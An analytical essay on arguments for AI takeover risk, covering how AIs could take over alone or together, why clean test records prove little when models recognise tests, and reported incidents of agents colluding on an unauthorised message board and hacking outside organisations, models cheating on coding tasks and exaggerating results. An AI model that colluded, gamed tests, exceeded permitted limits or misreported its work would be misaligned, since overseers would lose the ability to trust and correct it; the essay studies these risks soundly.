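Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point, which compounds to a fourfold increase over 16 points. The fourfold increase comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude gained the 16 points between February 2025, when coding agents were new and had no clear benefit, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably even further below the threshold.

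This suggests that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but the estimate averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They note OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for its own coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Progress can accelerate even below the threshold if a company keeps adding researchers and chips. The leading company may also extend its lead by earning more from its better model and buying more chips.

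An acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model involves two costly procedures and AI can improve only one of them. Progress will be rapid until that procedure costs almost nothing, and then the other will limit further progress. Some improvements have a ceiling. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency can only double it. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also end an acceleration early. Cunningham and colleagues also think that a narrow acceleration, in fields such as software and mathematics where a computer can check the answers, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would be less useful for taking over the world than equally fast progress in every field, though an AI that was exceptionally good at hacking might not need every other skill.

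The paper warns that small gaps in technical skill between developers could become large gaps in power. This is plausible, but the model does not establish it because it contains no competing developers. The size of the gap would depend on how quickly rivals could copy or steal what the leader had, and on whether the acceleration lasted longer than that took.

### When no single AI could take over alone

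People could lose control to AI even if no developer pulled far ahead. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive advantage, based on whether an AI would need others to seek power too and whether they would have to cooperate.

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. The single-shot argument is strongest in this case because only that one system has to go wrong. People could prevent any AI from gaining this advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it, for example by preventing power from concentrating and continually improving their defences. Carlsmith thinks this is worth trying, though it would be difficult if an AI could copy or improve itself very fast. No human has a unilateral advantage today, since even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who obey.

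Several AIs have a coordinated advantage if they can cooperate and could take over together. Every AI whose help is necessary would have to choose to join in. People might avoid such a takeover by relying less on AIs to restrain each other, or by making it hard for the AIs to communicate in secret.

Using AIs to stop another AI from taking over alone can make it possible for them all to take over together. Suppose a company has a research AI that could break into any computer system defended only by humans. The company puts a second AI in charge of security and has a third check the research AI's work. The research AI can no longer take over alone, but if the other two sided with it, no human could stop them. Carlsmith thinks it likely that people will eventually be unable to restrain the most powerful AIs without the help of other powerful AIs. Simpler software, tools that people can verify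 for themselves and technologies that favour defence might reduce this dependence.

The exchange is usually worth making, because a takeover then requires several AIs to go wrong instead of one. How much it helps depends on how different the AIs are. If the company used copies of the research AI as guards and they all shared its goal, Carlsmith would count them as one agent, and the unilateral advantage would remain. AIs from other companies would probably make better guards, though similar training could give them similar faults.

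Keeping AIs from communicating may also be difficult. Carlsmith thinks it could be an important defence against AIs only somewhat better than humans, but he expects it to be much harder with highly superintelligent ones, especially if they work together in settings that people cannot understand.

AIs might not need to communicate to take control. They have a short-term correlated advantage if people would lose control when many AIs sought power at around the same time, each for its own reasons. A war or natural disaster could give many AIs the same opportunity. One AI's attempt could also prompt others to act, because they hoped to share in its success or feared that people would search for similar systems afterwards. A commenter on Carlsmith's post suggests that almost any public event could serve as a signal. Carlsmith thinks this kind of advantage is even harder to avoid than the coordinated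 kind, because blocking communication would not prevent it. It would probably help if people could switch off many AIs at once while keeping hospitals, power stations and armies working.

With a long-term correlated advantage, the same thing happens over a longer period. One AI might escape in one country, and an unrelated AI might escape in another six months later. The AIs do not have to act at nearly the same time, but people have more time to respond. If people contain the first AI within six months, they can give their full attention to the second. People would lose control only if they repeatedly failed to notice the escapes or deal with them, so this kind of advantage is easier to avoid than the short-term kind.

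Another commenter on the post argues that people could lose meaningful control before any AI, or group of AIs, had a decisive advantage. Competition might push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AIs, and AIs might become able to take over only because of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar danger in which every AI does what its user wants, but people gradually lose control of society as a whole. Delaying any one launch or aligning any one system might then not prevent the outcome.

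## Judging how far survivable failures prepare for the critical try

Developers will work with weaker systems first, whether the danger comes from one AI or from many. They can watch those systems lie, cheat and break rules, and then correct them. Premise 3 is that this experience may not be enough to align a system that could take over.

### Learning something and learning enough

Hardly anyone disputes that developers can learn something about alignment before the critical try, since researchers already find and fix faults in existing models. Whether developers can learn enough is a much harder question, and the claim that they cannot is easily confused with the claim that they can learn nothing.

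In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He denies that experiments and failures before then teach nothing, and says that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between the two claims. Christiano expects experiments to give a lot of feedback about what works, so alignment research could proceed much like other research and development.

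The charge is only partly fair to *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The list acknowledges that people can gather all sorts of information from less powerful systems, but suggests that they may learn the most useful lessons too late. For decades, researchers built neural networks with a function called a sigmoid, which passes training signals poorly through many layers. They later found that a much simpler function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, worked far better. Yudkowsky expects developers to face the critical try with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids. His example illustrates the worry about how long such discoveries take, but it also supports Christiano, because trial and error did eventually find the better function.

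Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, complained in a comment on Christiano's post that talk of a "first critical try" downplays trial and error on non-critical tries. He pointed out that AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study deception. Carlsmith similarly argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that developers might catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from that. He adds that people sometimes get complicated technology right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

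Yudkowsky replied to this kind of criticism in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He says he never advised people to learn nothing from earlier AIs and rely on theory alone. He asks whether they will learn enough, which NASA failed to do with the Mars Observer. A commenter defends him with an example in which Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob replies that selling paintings brings in money, which doesn't answer her question.

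This makes Yudkowsky's position clearer but doesn't establish how much developers can learn. Marks makes the same point in a later comment on the essay. He thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that people can lower it substantially by preparing with weaker AIs. They can study those AIs, use them to do alignment research and strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how long developers have, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but rarely engages with the best reasons to expect it to work.

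Another commenter calls this a quantitative disagreement that the essay's historical examples cannot resolve. That seems right, since careful preparation fell short for the Mars Observer, but preparation for the moon landing was good enough. An assessor needs evidence about AI to know which is the better comparison.

### Whether the critical try comes first or last

One can also object to the word "first". Fairly general AI systems already exist, and they are too weak to overpower humanity. Developers will probably have aligned, or tried to align, many more before any system is strong enough. Aligning the system that could take over might then be better described as the last try, since it would come at the end of a long series. AIs would probably also have done much of the research behind it, so it would not be entirely a human try.

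This corrects the picture of developers switching on a superintelligence with no relevant experience, but a long series of successes can still end in a new kind of disaster. The Soviet reactor design used at Chernobyl worked for many years before one of the reactors exploded in 1986. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had already calculated, in classified reports, how it could explode under the conditions in which it did. The authorities considered a technical fix too expensive and relied on manuals that prohibited those conditions. The control room did not display a number that operators needed to tell whether they were about to break the rule. Experience and even a correct prediction did not prevent the disaster, because the people who had to act on the knowledge did not have it in a usable form.

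The order of the tries matters less than how much they have in common. Another commenter suggests calling a try more "firsty" the less it resembles all previous tries put together. Suppose people use nuclear weapons to deflect an asteroid they spotted ten years in advance. An identical asteroid spotted only six months in advance would be partly a new problem, and one too large for all the world's nuclear weapons to deflect would be almost entirely new. Similarly, the hundredth AI model might be more of a first try than the second was, if it were the first that could succeed in a takeover.

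### What may fail to carry over

A method that works on a weak AI may fail on a stronger one because the stronger one can do more. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and by 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot had built a steam-powered vehicle. By one account, he left out the brakes and crashed it into a wall. Steam pumps don't need brakes, so decades of experience with them would not have revealed the mistake. Similarly, a company might rely on people to check its AI's plans, and discover the weakness of this method only when the plans became too complicated for the checkers to understand.

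In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), Holden Karnofsky compares research on weaker AIs to testing human medicines on mice. He thought that AI systems at the time were not advanced enough to show the behaviour researchers most wanted to study, such as deceiving and manipulating people. More recent models do deceive people in experiments, so the comparison is now less apt. Karnofsky also compares preparing for AIs far beyond human ability to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials, and experiments on current models have helped much less with that preparation.

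An AI may also behave differently when it has new opportunities, even if its abilities stay the same, as the mock dictator Bob might once he had an army. Working in a group may be one such opportunity. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents with a common goal produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. If a company tests one agent and then puts a thousand to work together, its test may therefore not predict how the group will behave.

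The hardest case is an AI that behaves well because it knows it is too weak to succeed or is being watched. Karnofsky compares it to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. He also borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some only want to please the child, and some want to steal the company. All of them have a reason to do well in the interview, and the child would struggle to tell them apart.

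Hiding the cameras would help with an AI that behaves well only when watched, but not with one that is waiting until it is stronger. Such an AI might mistake a test for a real situation and still behave well, because it correctly judges that an attempt to take over would fail. To see how it would behave with a real chance of success, researchers would have to convince it that it had one, which becomes harder as AIs get better at judging their own situation. Some misaligned AIs will be impatient or clumsy enough to reveal themselves earlier, and Marks hopes researchers will study these.

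### What a clean test record proves

The importance of these differences is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a company gives an AI 300 chances to steal money in simulations and it never takes one. If the AI stole in 1% of such cases, the probability of no thefts in 300 independent tests would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure put the upper limit at about 3/n. The company would need about 3,000 clean tests to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about three million to lower it to one in a million.

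A limit of 1% is not very reassuring for an AI that acts often. An AI that stole in 0.1% of cases would probably pass all 300 tests. But given 1,000 real opportunities to steal, it would have a 63% chance of stealing at least once.

The calculation also assumes the tests are independent. The company might have written ten scenarios and made thirty slightly different versions of each. If the AI behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the company has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is about 26%.

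Most importantly, the tests must be like a random sample of the situations that the AI will face in use. If the AI recognises some of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the tests it fails to recognise are evidence of how it would behave in a real case.

| Tests the AI recognises | Tests that count | Upper limit on its real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% |
| 50% | 150 | 2% |
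| 90% | 30 | 10% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

Every row shows the same record of 300 tests and no thefts, so a company that does not know how often its AI recognises a test cannot tell which row applies to it.

Tests run before the critical try cannot give an AI a real chance to take over the world, because any test that did would itself be a critical try. So however many tests the AI passes, the results cannot statistically guarantee how it would behave if it had that chance. Developers would need some understanding of why the AI behaved well in the tests, and a reason to think that the cause would still operate when the AI was much more powerful.

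### Models that recognise tests

AI models recognise some tests and behave differently when they do. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), they trained models to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, using 26 evaluations (more than 180 environments in total) that were unlike the training situations.

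The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. When the researchers tested whether this mattered, they found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of the evaluation. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

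The training may also have made the models less willing to act covertly in real use, so this result does not mean that it failed. But the 0.4% failure rate comes from a mixture of tests the models recognised and tests they did not, so the rate in real use could be higher, and the experiment does not establish how much higher. Researchers noticed the problem because the models wrote down their suspicions. A model that recognised a test without writing that down would be harder to catch.

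### Using AIs to do alignment research

Weaker AIs can also help developers prepare by doing some of the research. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which its Claude model, working as an automated alignment researcher, tried to fix ten alignment failures in other models, including deception, flattery and answering disguised harmful requests. Claude developed training methods, tested them and refined them based on the results.

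Claude found methods that reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. A method could have done this by teaching a model to pass a particular test, so Anthropic also tried the best methods on tests it had withheld from Claude. Anthropic also used Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations in which somebody tries to provoke bad behaviour. The methods still worked, including on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had practised on.

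On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If the model had started with a score of 60 out of 100, Claude would have raised it to 94 and the human researchers to 68.

These results are good evidence for Christiano's view that alignment can benefit from ordinary trial and error, and they suggest that AIs could make that process much faster. Anthropic checked for some of the ways a fix might not carry over, which makes the study more useful than one that reported only the scores Claude was trying to improve.

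But the study concerned failures that researchers already knew about and could measure. Claude could tell whether a method was working by running a test and looking at the score. It could not have done this for a failure that appeared only when an AI was powerful enough to take over. The step to a model 4.7 times larger is also fairly small compared with the difference between today's models and a superintelligence. The methods might carry over much further, but this experiment cannot establish that.

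Relying on automated researchers adds another risk, because misaligned ones could sabotage the work or recommend methods that left their own faults in place. Developers would therefore need to align the researchers before trusting them to align anything else.

### The Hugging Face incident

Developers also learn from unplanned failures. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them.

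OpenAI had been running the agents in an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

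The incident is a clear example of a survivable failure. It showed that agents could get around the barriers between them, cooperate on a large scale and attack an outside company during a test. Before then, a developer might have assumed that agents in separate environments would act independently. Carlsmith's coordinated advantage depends on AIs being able to cooperate, so it is useful to learn that they can before any group of them is able to take over.

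It also supports Marks's prediction that some dangerous behaviour will appear while people can still correct it. OpenAI investigated and paused some of its training, and outside organisations examined what the agents had done. A failure that leads to this kind of response can make later systems safer.

The timing is less encouraging, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended, four days after the victim made it public. A week was short enough in this case, but a more capable group of agents might do irreversible damage in that time. The agents' apparent motive also limits what developers can infer from the attack. Removing the incentive to investigate a scoring system might prevent a similar attack without affecting an AI that wanted power for some other reason.

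### Putting up Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan that depends on catching and correcting mistakes. It assumes that developers will not understand alignment well enough to know in advance whether a method will work, so the plan is designed to help them notice when it fails.

A developer begins with a model that has learned from large amounts of data and trains it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Throughout this training, the developer audits the model with several methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If the developer finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again with a change that should remove the cause. Once the audits stop finding warning signs, the developer releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears during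 the release, the developer looks for the cause again. If the model keeps failing in the same way, the developer has to change plans.

Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found that the model was gaming its coding tasks, and it partly fixed this by changing the training.

The plan will work only if this process produces a model that passes the audits after fairly few attempts, and if such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic says it is not certain of either. It thinks about half a dozen good checks would be enough, because a model would have to hide its intentions from all of them at once. It also wants researchers who know about every check to build deliberately misaligned models and see whether any get through. If any do, the checks need improvement, but catching them all would be only indirect evidence of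 safety, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

Each time a developer changes a model because it failed an audit, the change may make the model better aligned or just better at passing audits. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks might repeat this process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of attempts might be too many.

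The confidence a pass deserves also depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose half of all training attempts do, and the audits catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. Of every 100 attempts, 50 aligned models and five misaligned ones would pass, so one passing model in eleven would be misaligned. If 90 of the 100 attempts produced a misaligned model, the same audits would pass ten aligned models and nine misaligned ones, so nearly half of the passing models would be misaligned.

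In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release would clearly have missed. Events in 2026 made this less reassuring. That July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty cybersecurity evaluations. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and it could not identify a single root cause.

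A test might have caught the problem before these incidents. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at it, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the permitted limits. The plan should work this way when monitoring finds something that the audits missed. But by then the models had already affected outside organisations, and a developer can add a test afterwards only if the failure was survivable. Anthropic also says that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to identify before release.

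*Putting up Bumpers* is meant for early AGI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. Anthropic expects its main assumptions to start failing with systems that reason much better than people, because existing training methods may stop working and the systems may get around the checks in ways no human tester thought of. It hopes that aligned AI researchers will have found better methods by then. The plan therefore aims to prepare developers for a more dangerous try later. But many AIs at the level of human experts might be able to take over together, in which case the first critical try could come while developers were still relying on this plan.

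### Questions to ask of evidence from weaker systems

Somebody who has to judge whether tests and past failures justify running a more powerful AI should ask:

- What could the new system do that the tested ones could not? A developer should be able to say which abilities and opportunities are new, and why its safety methods would still work.
- Would a misaligned system have had a reason to misbehave in the tests? If it would have expected to fail or to face correction, its good behaviour is weak evidence.
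- How often did the system recognise a test, and how do researchers know? It is better to measure how behaviour changes with this awareness than to count only the times when a model mentions it.
- How many of the tests were really independent, and what failure rate could they have missed? The answer matters more if the system will act millions of times.
- Did the developer use the same tests to improve the system? Results on withheld tests are more convincing.
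- Have researchers deliberately built misaligned systems to see whether the tests catch them? They should know as much about the tests as a very capable AI might work out.
- Did anyone test the system in groups as large as those in which it will work?
- When something went wrong outside the tests, had the tests given any warning? It also matters who noticed, how long that took and whether the damage was still reversible.
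- Did the developer find the cause of each failure, or only stop the behaviour that revealed it? A repair is more likely to carry over if it removes the cause.
- What result would persuade the developer to stop, and would it have enough time to respond?

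## Estimating whether an aligned AGI takes longer to build than an arbitrarily valued one

According to premise 4, a developer who aligns an AGI will finish it later than one who skips that work. Estimates of the delay are based on comparisons with other engineering and guesses about the extra work.

### The 2017 proposition

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky imagines two projects with similar computing power and the same ideas about how to build AGI. A careful project hurries where it can, but keeps its chance of producing an aligned advanced AI above 25%. A corner-cutting project skips every precaution and produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on what it can do. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time rather than total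 staff hours.

If the corner-cutting project takes T months, the claim is:

extra time ≥ min(0.5 × T, 24 months)

Under this claim, a careful project would need at least three extra months if its rival took six months, and at least 12 extra months if its rival took 24. Once the rival takes more than four years, the minimum extra time stays at two years, so a project whose rival took ten years would need at least 20% more time.

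The 25% threshold is low, since a project that just meets it will probably fail. A developer who wanted a 90% chance of success would presumably take longer. The aligned AGI Yudkowsky has in mind carries out only limited tasks, and he thinks even this would take longer to build than an unlimited superintelligence with arbitrary goals.

He wrote the page for people who accept the orthogonality thesis but doubt that alignment would cause much delay. He says he has trouble seeing what their objection could be.

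### What other engineering suggests

Yudkowsky lists six demands, each of which he thinks usually adds at least 50% to development time. They include safety of any kind, reliable behaviour in a new situation that nobody can test in advance, and conformity to a user's complicated wishes. He says it would be unusual for a system that had to meet two of them not to take at least 50% longer. An aligned AGI would have to meet all six.

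He supports this with examples from other fields. Engineers check a space probe with extraordinary care because they cannot reach it after launch, and AI developers are in a similar position before a critical try. But a probe that stops working is useless to its owner, so even a hurried space agency would do much of the checking. Yudkowsky also remarks that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, but a rocket that explodes is also useless to its owner. A misaligned AGI might work very well until it took over, so its developer would have less reason to work on safety.

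His software examples fit some parts of an AI project better than others. NASA has produced almost entirely bug-free code at about 100 times the usual cost per line, with several reviews of every element. The developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, kept their code smaller than that of some Linux projects. A careful AI developer could apply both methods to the program that limits an AI's access to other computers. The AI itself is different, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. One round of training can improve its behaviour in many situations at once, which might make safety cheaper than in ordinary software. But no reviewer can read billions of learned numbers and confirm that the improvement will last. NASA's figure also measures cost rather than time, and an organisation can pay more reviewers without taking 100 times as long.

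Encryption is a closer match. An amateur can quickly write a code that he believes is secure, while specialists spend much longer looking for ways to break theirs. AI developers similarly employ people to provoke bad behaviour in their models. A developer who hurried this testing could, like the amateur, miss flaws and sincerely believe the system was safe.

Surgery and nuclear power are looser comparisons. Yudkowsky thinks operating on people takes surgeons at least 50% longer than equally complex operations on plants would if they were allowed to kill 10% of the plants. But caution slows a surgeon's every movement, whereas a computer can train a model for weeks between checks. He also compares nuclear power stations with coal-fired ones, which use a different technology, but both AI projects would use the same technology. A better comparison would be between a reactor with a containment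 building and an identical reactor without one.

These examples make some delay very plausible. They support the 50% figure much less strongly, because Yudkowsky chose fields where safety is expensive and did not measure the delay in any of them.

He also cites the history of AI, including the story that researchers once assigned computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. This is a good reason to distrust low estimates of the work alignment will take, but it is also a reason to distrust low estimates for the rest of the AGI. If both took twice as long as expected, the delay from alignment would double in months but not change as a percentage.

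### Where the extra months would go

Yudkowsky then lists precautions that could slow an AGI project in particular:

- The developers let the AGI improve only small, fairly safe parts of itself, and do by hand some of the work that a rival's AGI would do for itself.
- They build tools for inspecting its reasoning, and perhaps a separate AI, trained on different data, to look for problems.
- They don't use an enormous neural network for any part whose workings they need to understand.
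- They avoid rented computers, such as Amazon's, because they don't trust another company with the code.
- People approve every major action. Before the AGI acts, they ask what it expects to happen, while colleagues examine its internal reasoning.
- When something surprising happens, they stop until they understand it, and don't simply try patches until the system runs again.

The ban on enormous neural networks is the most outdated precaution, because today's leading systems depend on them. Avoiding them might require a completely different research programme, which could take far more than 50% longer, while using them avoids that delay but drops the precaution. Other precautions are now partly normal practice. AI companies already monitor their models and inspect their reasoning, so a less careful project would also spend time on some of this work.

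Human approval may matter more than it did in 2017, because AI agents now do much of the coding at AI companies. Suppose a company's agents could run 100 experiments a day, but its staff could check only 20. The company would work at a fifth of its possible speed if every experiment needed approval, but the staff could easily keep up if only one in ten did. The delay depends on how many actions are important enough to need approval, and how reliably the company can identify them.

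Yudkowsky doesn't think his conclusion depends on this list. Engineers didn't know in advance that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's boosters, would fail, so they couldn't protect the shuttle by strengthening only those. AI developers also don't know which part of their system is weakest, so they would have to take precautions everywhere. This is a strong argument that a careful project will do more work. How much later it finishes depends on whether the rest of the project has to wait for that work.

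### Which costs slow a developer in a race

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he wrote while leading alignment work at OpenAI, separates the burdens of alignment into lost performance, development expenses and delay before release. Dividing these further makes it easier to see which of them matter in a race.

| Alignment cost | Example | When it delays an AGI |
|---|---|---|
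| Research done once | Finding a way to check work that people cannot understand | The AGI is otherwise ready before the research is finished |
| Extra development and testing | Auditing a model and retraining it | The next step has to wait for the result |
| Extra computing power | Running a second AI to monitor the first | The developer cannot get enough chips for both |
| Weaker performance | Safety training makes a model worse at coding | The developer uses that model to build the next one |
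| Limits on use | A model refuses some legitimate requests | Lost sales leave less money for research |

Suppose a company needs 24 months to make an AI capable enough. A six-month study of monitoring methods adds no delay if another team does it during those 24 months. A two-month audit of the finished AI adds two months, even if it employs only five people. A precaution that adds delay may therefore let a rival finish first, even if it costs much less than one that adds none.

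If a company publishes a better way to align models, its rivals can use it too, and the company loses less by having paid for the research. Leike argues that developers should share such progress freely. Developers can also reuse their own work. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions, but could later produce a fairly good one in three months because it already had much of the code and data. Leike warns that this saving won't last, because the same methods will eventually fail as models become more capable.

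In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) distinguishes problems that can be solved once from problems that keep returning. Builders can use fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than the ones they were invented for, whereas computer security needs continuing work because each new system gives attackers new opportunities. Most technologies involve both kinds of problem, and he expects safety to require the most resources partway through their development. Weak systems need little protection and mature ones benefit from completed research, but developers in between have to both do the research and put protections in place.

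This makes an average misleading. Suppose safety work makes the first 20 months of a 24-month project 10% longer and doubles the length of the last four. The total delay is six months, or 25%, but four of those months come at the end. Safety work that had slowed a developer only slightly for nearly two years could suddenly double the remaining time, just as rivals were about to finish.

Extra computing power is often the easiest cost to limit. If an AI answers every question twice and a checker picks the better answer, the cost of answering doubles. But *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests reserving expensive, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If these agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones and handled exactly 1% of tasks, the average cost would rise by only 9%. However, the developer would have to recognise dangerous tasks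 in advance, and a scheming AI might turn an ordinary coding task into a dangerous one.

Limits on use have the least direct effect on how long an AGI takes to build. OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people went on to use the competitors. Leike notes that other differences between the products might explain this. Even if the restrictions did lose customers, OpenAI's researchers could still have used an unrestricted version. Developers can measure whether alignment training weakens the performance of current models, and they sometimes find that it improves their scores.

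*Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Christiano with distinguishing between helping developers meet the extra demands of alignment and reducing those demands. A government could give careful developers more chips, but no amount of money would directly shorten research that has to happen in a fixed order.

### Why more staff may not shorten the delay

Soares, who wrote the 2025 book with Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an imaginary research programme. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

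Forty perfectly efficient researchers could complete the programme in 25 years. Four would each do one long piece, and the other 36 would each do five short ones. A team of 4,000 would still need 25 years, because nobody could speed up the long pieces.

Soares uses the illustration to criticise researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that they advance alignment even more. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and one of their projects completes all 900 years of divisible work but brings AGI two years closer. The project has done 90% of the work, but the long pieces need 25 years and only 24 remain, so the alignment work can no longer be finished before AGI arrives.

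The same reasoning applies to a shorter race. Suppose a corner-cutting project takes 24 months, and alignment requires 30 months of research that must be done in sequence. A careful developer that starts at the same time will finish at least six months later, however many people it hires. If it had begun the research a year earlier, only 18 months of it would remain when the race starts, and the research would cause no delay.

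All these numbers are invented, and Soares says his real view is more complicated. The important question is how much alignment research has to happen in sequence. Soares expects a lot, because he thinks alignment needs new concepts, like those behind Einstein's general relativity. Somebody may have to spend years finding the right way to think about a problem before others can build on it, and a field may need several rounds of this. Observing how AI models behave is much easier to divide among many people. Someone who expects alignment to advance mainly through experiments, as Christiano does, should therefore expect fewer sequential steps and more benefit from extra staff.

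AI could speed up the long pieces of work in a way that adding people could not. An AI that reasoned ten times as fast as a person might get through 25 years of thinking in two and a half. It would still have to wait for any experiments, including long training runs. And a rival could use an equally fast AI to build its own AGI sooner.

### The case that alignment is part of usefulness

People who expect little delay argue that developers must do most alignment work anyway to have something worth selling. Early language models continued a user's text, whether or not that helped the user. Alignment researchers helped change this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) points out that every major AI company adopted RLHF, including some that seemed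 to care little about alignment, because they needed it to compete.

Leike reports that people preferred a small version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained in this way, to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. A company that skipped this training to save time would have lost customers to one that used it.

The same argument applies more strongly to an AGI with arbitrary goals. If its owner asked for a better battery, the AGI would design one only if that served its own goals. Otherwise, it might ignore the request or use the laboratory for something else. Investors would not knowingly spend billions on such a system. On this view, the corner-cutting project in Yudkowsky's proposition is a poor model of real competitors, because they would want their AGI to do what they asked.

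Aligning an AI may also take less work than it seemed to in 2017. Yudkowsky expected that teaching an AI to recognise concepts involving human values would take separate work from teaching it about ordinary objects, but language models learn about both from the same text. They can discuss why a particular lie is cruel, though no programmer defined cruelty for them. According to *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), models learn in their first stage of training what is good and bad, and later training quickly moves them towards the good.

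That essay relies partly on an experiment in which Apollo Research had a model trade shares and pressed it to use inside information. The rate of misconduct fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. The essay concludes that the model was trying to do what it thought its managers wanted. If so, better instructions might fix many apparent failures of alignment. The essay also predicts that developers will use each aligned model to help align the next.

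Readers of the essay described less obedient models. One reader asked a model for quotations from a PDF and got convincing fabrications, even after insisting on real ones. Another cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even though it had been told to say if a task was impossible. Some readers saw the fabricated quotations as simple unreliability, but the cheating is harder to explain that way because the model had already been told what the users wanted.

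The delay could also shrink if AI did most of the alignment research. In 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, discusses the plan. Anthropic's automated researcher has reduced ten known alignment failures, and the company regards human researchers' time as the bottleneck in such work.

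Automated researchers would not need to be efficient. Leike gives the example of alignment work that would cost 1% as much as developing the new AI. If safety precautions made the automated researchers eleven times as expensive, the work would still cost only 11% as much.

A race depends on how much AI speeds up alignment compared with everything else. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often exaggerated what they had achieved, especially on tasks that were hard to check. Much safety research is hard to check, so such faults may slow it more than they slow capabilities research. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, gave about a 70% chance that the problems he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar problems would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check.

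Suppose that without AI's help a project that skipped alignment would take 24 months, and alignment would add 12. If AI made the main work four times as fast but alignment only twice as fast, each would take six months. The delay from alignment would fall from 12 months to six, but alignment would now lengthen the project by 100% instead of 50%.

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, supports automating alignment research but gives reasons not to rely on that alone. Aligning the automated researchers might itself require solving some of the hard problems. They might also have too little time if developers waited until the end of a race to use them.

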